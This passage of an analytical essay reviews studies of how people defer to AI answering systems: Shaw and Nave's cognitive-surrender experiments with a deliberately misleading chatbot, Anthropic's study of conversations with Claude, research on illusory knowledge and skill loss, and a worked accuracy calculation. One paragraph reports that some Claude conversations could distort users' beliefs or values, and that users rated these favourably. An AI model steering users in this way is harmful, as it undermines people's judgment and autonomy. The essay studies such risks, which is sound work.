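In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) try to measure cognitive surrender, the unreflective deference that Gutoreva and colleagues warned against. Their participants answered seven questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a coat and a scarf cost €110 together and the coat costs €100 more than the scarf, many people immediately think the scarf costs €10, but it costs €5.

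In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

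The 80% figure probably exaggerates how much people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and those working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who had already decided that the scarf cost €10 would count as following the chatbot when it agreed with her. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, because it shows that the chatbot led some people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

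Using the chatbot may have been reasonable. Assuming its right and wrong answers were equally common, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, more than they would have alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more reliable system can be the best policy. Their experiment can't distinguish someone who copied an answer without thinking from someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

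In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered scores but didn't make people clearly better or worse at telling good advice from bad. In the third, some participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among those without rewards or feedback. But they still got only 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer alone. So people who are able to solve a problem don't always use that ability to check a machine.

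For the pharmacist, then, keeping up her knowledge of drugs may not be enough. She also needs time and a reason to check, and she needs to find out when she was wrong. Unlike the participants in the experiment, she has professional training and the questions are in her own field, and her system is presumably wrong much less often than half the time. That gives her better grounds for trusting it, but less practice in catching its mistakes. Answers to seven puzzles are far too little evidence for Shaw and Nave's claim, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation.

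Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* examines deference outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality or values, or lead her to act against those values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though it was more common when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 such conversations a week on a service with 100 million weekly conversations.

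This rate isn't comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because Anthropic's figure would not include a person who accepts a wrong answer about a scarf. Anthropic's study also relied on software to classify conversations and had no record of what most people did afterwards, so it measures risk in the conversations rather than actual harm to people.

### What people believe they understand

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil tested whether looking things up makes people overestimate their own knowledge. Some participants searched the Internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, while others could not use it. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves more highly, even in versions of the experiment where the search found nothing useful. They seem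 to have mistaken access to information for their own knowledge.

An answering system might strengthen this effect, since it supplies a finished explanation while a search engine supplies links. The evidence so far is mixed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, while their accuracy rose by only about five points. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers. But people can be confident in an answer without believing they understand it, as when someone copies a sum from a calculator and knows she couldn't have worked it out herself.

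Studies that ask people about their learning sometimes find that they notice when they have learned less with AI. The programmers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's study reported learning less than the others. Some said they had felt lazy, or wished they had paid more attention to the library. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, describes an experiment by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun in which 1,100 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice about it. Those who used ChatGPT instead of a web search tended to write shorter essays with fewer facts. Cash and colleagues add that AI users in the study felt less ownership of what they had learned, so they apparently didn't mistake the machine's knowledge for their own.

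The difference may come from what people have just done. A programmer who has watched an assistant write her code has an obvious reason to doubt that she learned much. Someone who has read a clear explanation of how a zip works may feel that she understood it, and discover the gaps only when she has to explain it to a child. A better test would ask people to predict their scores before taking a quiz, because their predictions could be checked against the results.

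People can also be wrong about what they wrote themselves. In a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo that Frankel describes, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word to the file, the volunteers were highly confident that it had always been there. Otto would be in the same position if somebody wrote in his notebook. An answering system that stores a user's notes could change them by accident, and this experiment gives little reason to expect the user to notice.

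### Skills and general abilities

Many people fear that relying on AI will make them worse at thinking in general. Cash and colleagues separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). They expect people who hand over a skill entirely to lose it or never acquire it. They are less worried about basic abilities, because these are hard to change. People who train on memory puzzles, for example, get better at those puzzles but not much better at anything else.

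This argument is reasonable but indirect. Training adds a few hours of practice to an ordinary life, whereas constant use of AI could remove practice from most of a person's day, so it might have effects that training doesn't. Cash and colleagues also point out that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. They leave open whether years of relying on AI could have a similar effect, especially on young children.

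Two widely reported studies don't settle this. In one, Nataliya Kos'myna and colleagues at MIT measured the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. Frankel reports that those who used ChatGPT had the lowest connectivity between brain regions and found it harder to quote their essays afterwards. But people who let a machine write for them have less to do and less to remember, and low brain activity during a task isn't in itself damage. People who first wrote an essay on their own and later rewrote it with ChatGPT kept their connectivity high.

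The other study, by Michael Gerlich, assessed 666 people. Those aged 17 to 25 said they relied on AI more than people over 46 did, and their critical thinking scores were about 45% lower. The two groups also differ in education, experience and much else, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the gap. It's equally possible that people who find critical thinking difficult are more inclined to use AI.

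### When reliance lowers accuracy

Suppose people answer 90% of questions correctly with a machine. Without it, a practised person gets 80% right, and someone who has grown reliant on it gets only 70%. If the machine is absent for a share *x* of the questions, the reliant person's average is

90(1 − *x*) + 70*x* = 90 − 20*x*.

This falls below 80 only when *x* is more than one half. So as long as the machine is available more than half the time, a person who relies on it does better than a practised person who never uses it. Few people would accept an answering system that was down half the time.

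Instead of refusing the machine, someone could use it whenever it works and still practise enough to keep her skill. Her average would be 90 − 10*x*.

| Share of questions without the machine | Never uses it | Relies on it | Uses it and stays practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| 25% | 80% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 80% | 75% | 82.5% |

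The person who stays practised does at least as well as the others in every row, but her advantage over the reliant person may be small. If the machine is unavailable for 1% of questions, she gets one more answer right in every 1,000. A pharmacy chain could reasonably spend its training budget on something else.

The calculation's most serious omission is that it assumes no one corrects the machine's errors. When the machine is running, it gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Suppose the practised person notices and corrects 40 of these, the reliant person corrects ten, and neither rejects any correct answers. The practised person then gets 94% right and the reliant person 91%, even if the machine never breaks down. That is a difference of 30 answers in 1,000, whereas occasional breakdowns make a difference of one. The value of practice therefore depends much more on how many of the machine's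 errors a practised person catches than on how often the machine breaks down.

Nobody has a good estimate of that number for pharmacists. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who learn with AI may be worse at finding faults, while Shaw and Nave's suggest that people who could find them often don't look. The number will also change as machines improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. An average also doesn't show whether the same unnoticed error reaches patients in every pharmacy.

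The calculation also depends on having a practised person, whose 80% comes from years of work, perhaps before the machine arrived. A newcomer might never reach that level. People who trained with the machine from the start might get only 60% right without it. They would then do worse overall than a practised person who never uses the machine if it were unavailable for more than a third of questions. It would also become harder to find someone who can teach the next newcomers or judge whether a new version of the machine is better than the last.

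Finally, the table counts only correct answers, so it leaves out the value of judging for oneself and a litigant's entitlement, as Smith sees it, to a judge's own decision. No level of accuracy would settle how much these matter.

### Which studies would settle more

The experiments mostly lasted an hour or a few months, and several used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer systems make fewer mistakes and can complete whole tasks without a person asking each question in turn. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such systems, because users won't have to stop and think about what to ask.

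Researchers could test whether experienced people lose skill by introducing an AI tool at many clinics in random order over several years, using the clinics still waiting for it as a comparison. Doctors would regularly do some cases with the tool switched off. They would also review recorded cases with planted errors, so that no patient was at risk, and predict their own results, which would complete the four measurements. Doctors at some clinics could also practise without AI every month, to test whether practice prevents any loss of skill and how much they need.

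Researchers should also follow doctors after taking the tool away. Doctors whose results recovered within a week had probably only become less watchful, while those who needed months of training to recover had lost a skill.

Newcomers need a separate study. A professional body could randomly assign trainee pharmacists to use an answering system from their first day, to start after two years, or to use one that asks for their own answer first. After five years, examiners could compare how well they worked alone and how many errors planted in the system's answers they caught. If the first group did as well as the others on both measures, fears about newcomers would look exaggerated. If that group caught fewer planted errors but did equally well in ordinary work, a pharmacy chain would miss the difference if it looked only at daily results.

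Testing effects on basic abilities, such as attention and working memory, would take longest, because the effects Cash and colleagues worry about might appear only in people who had relied on AI since childhood. Schools could vary the age at which pupils start using AI and test these abilities for a decade.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI would be difficult. The tasks in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies took only about an hour, yet about 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway in the first pilot, and about a quarter did in the second, after more explicit warnings. Researchers who want to know what people can do without AI may have to start soon, while there are still enough people who learned their work without it.
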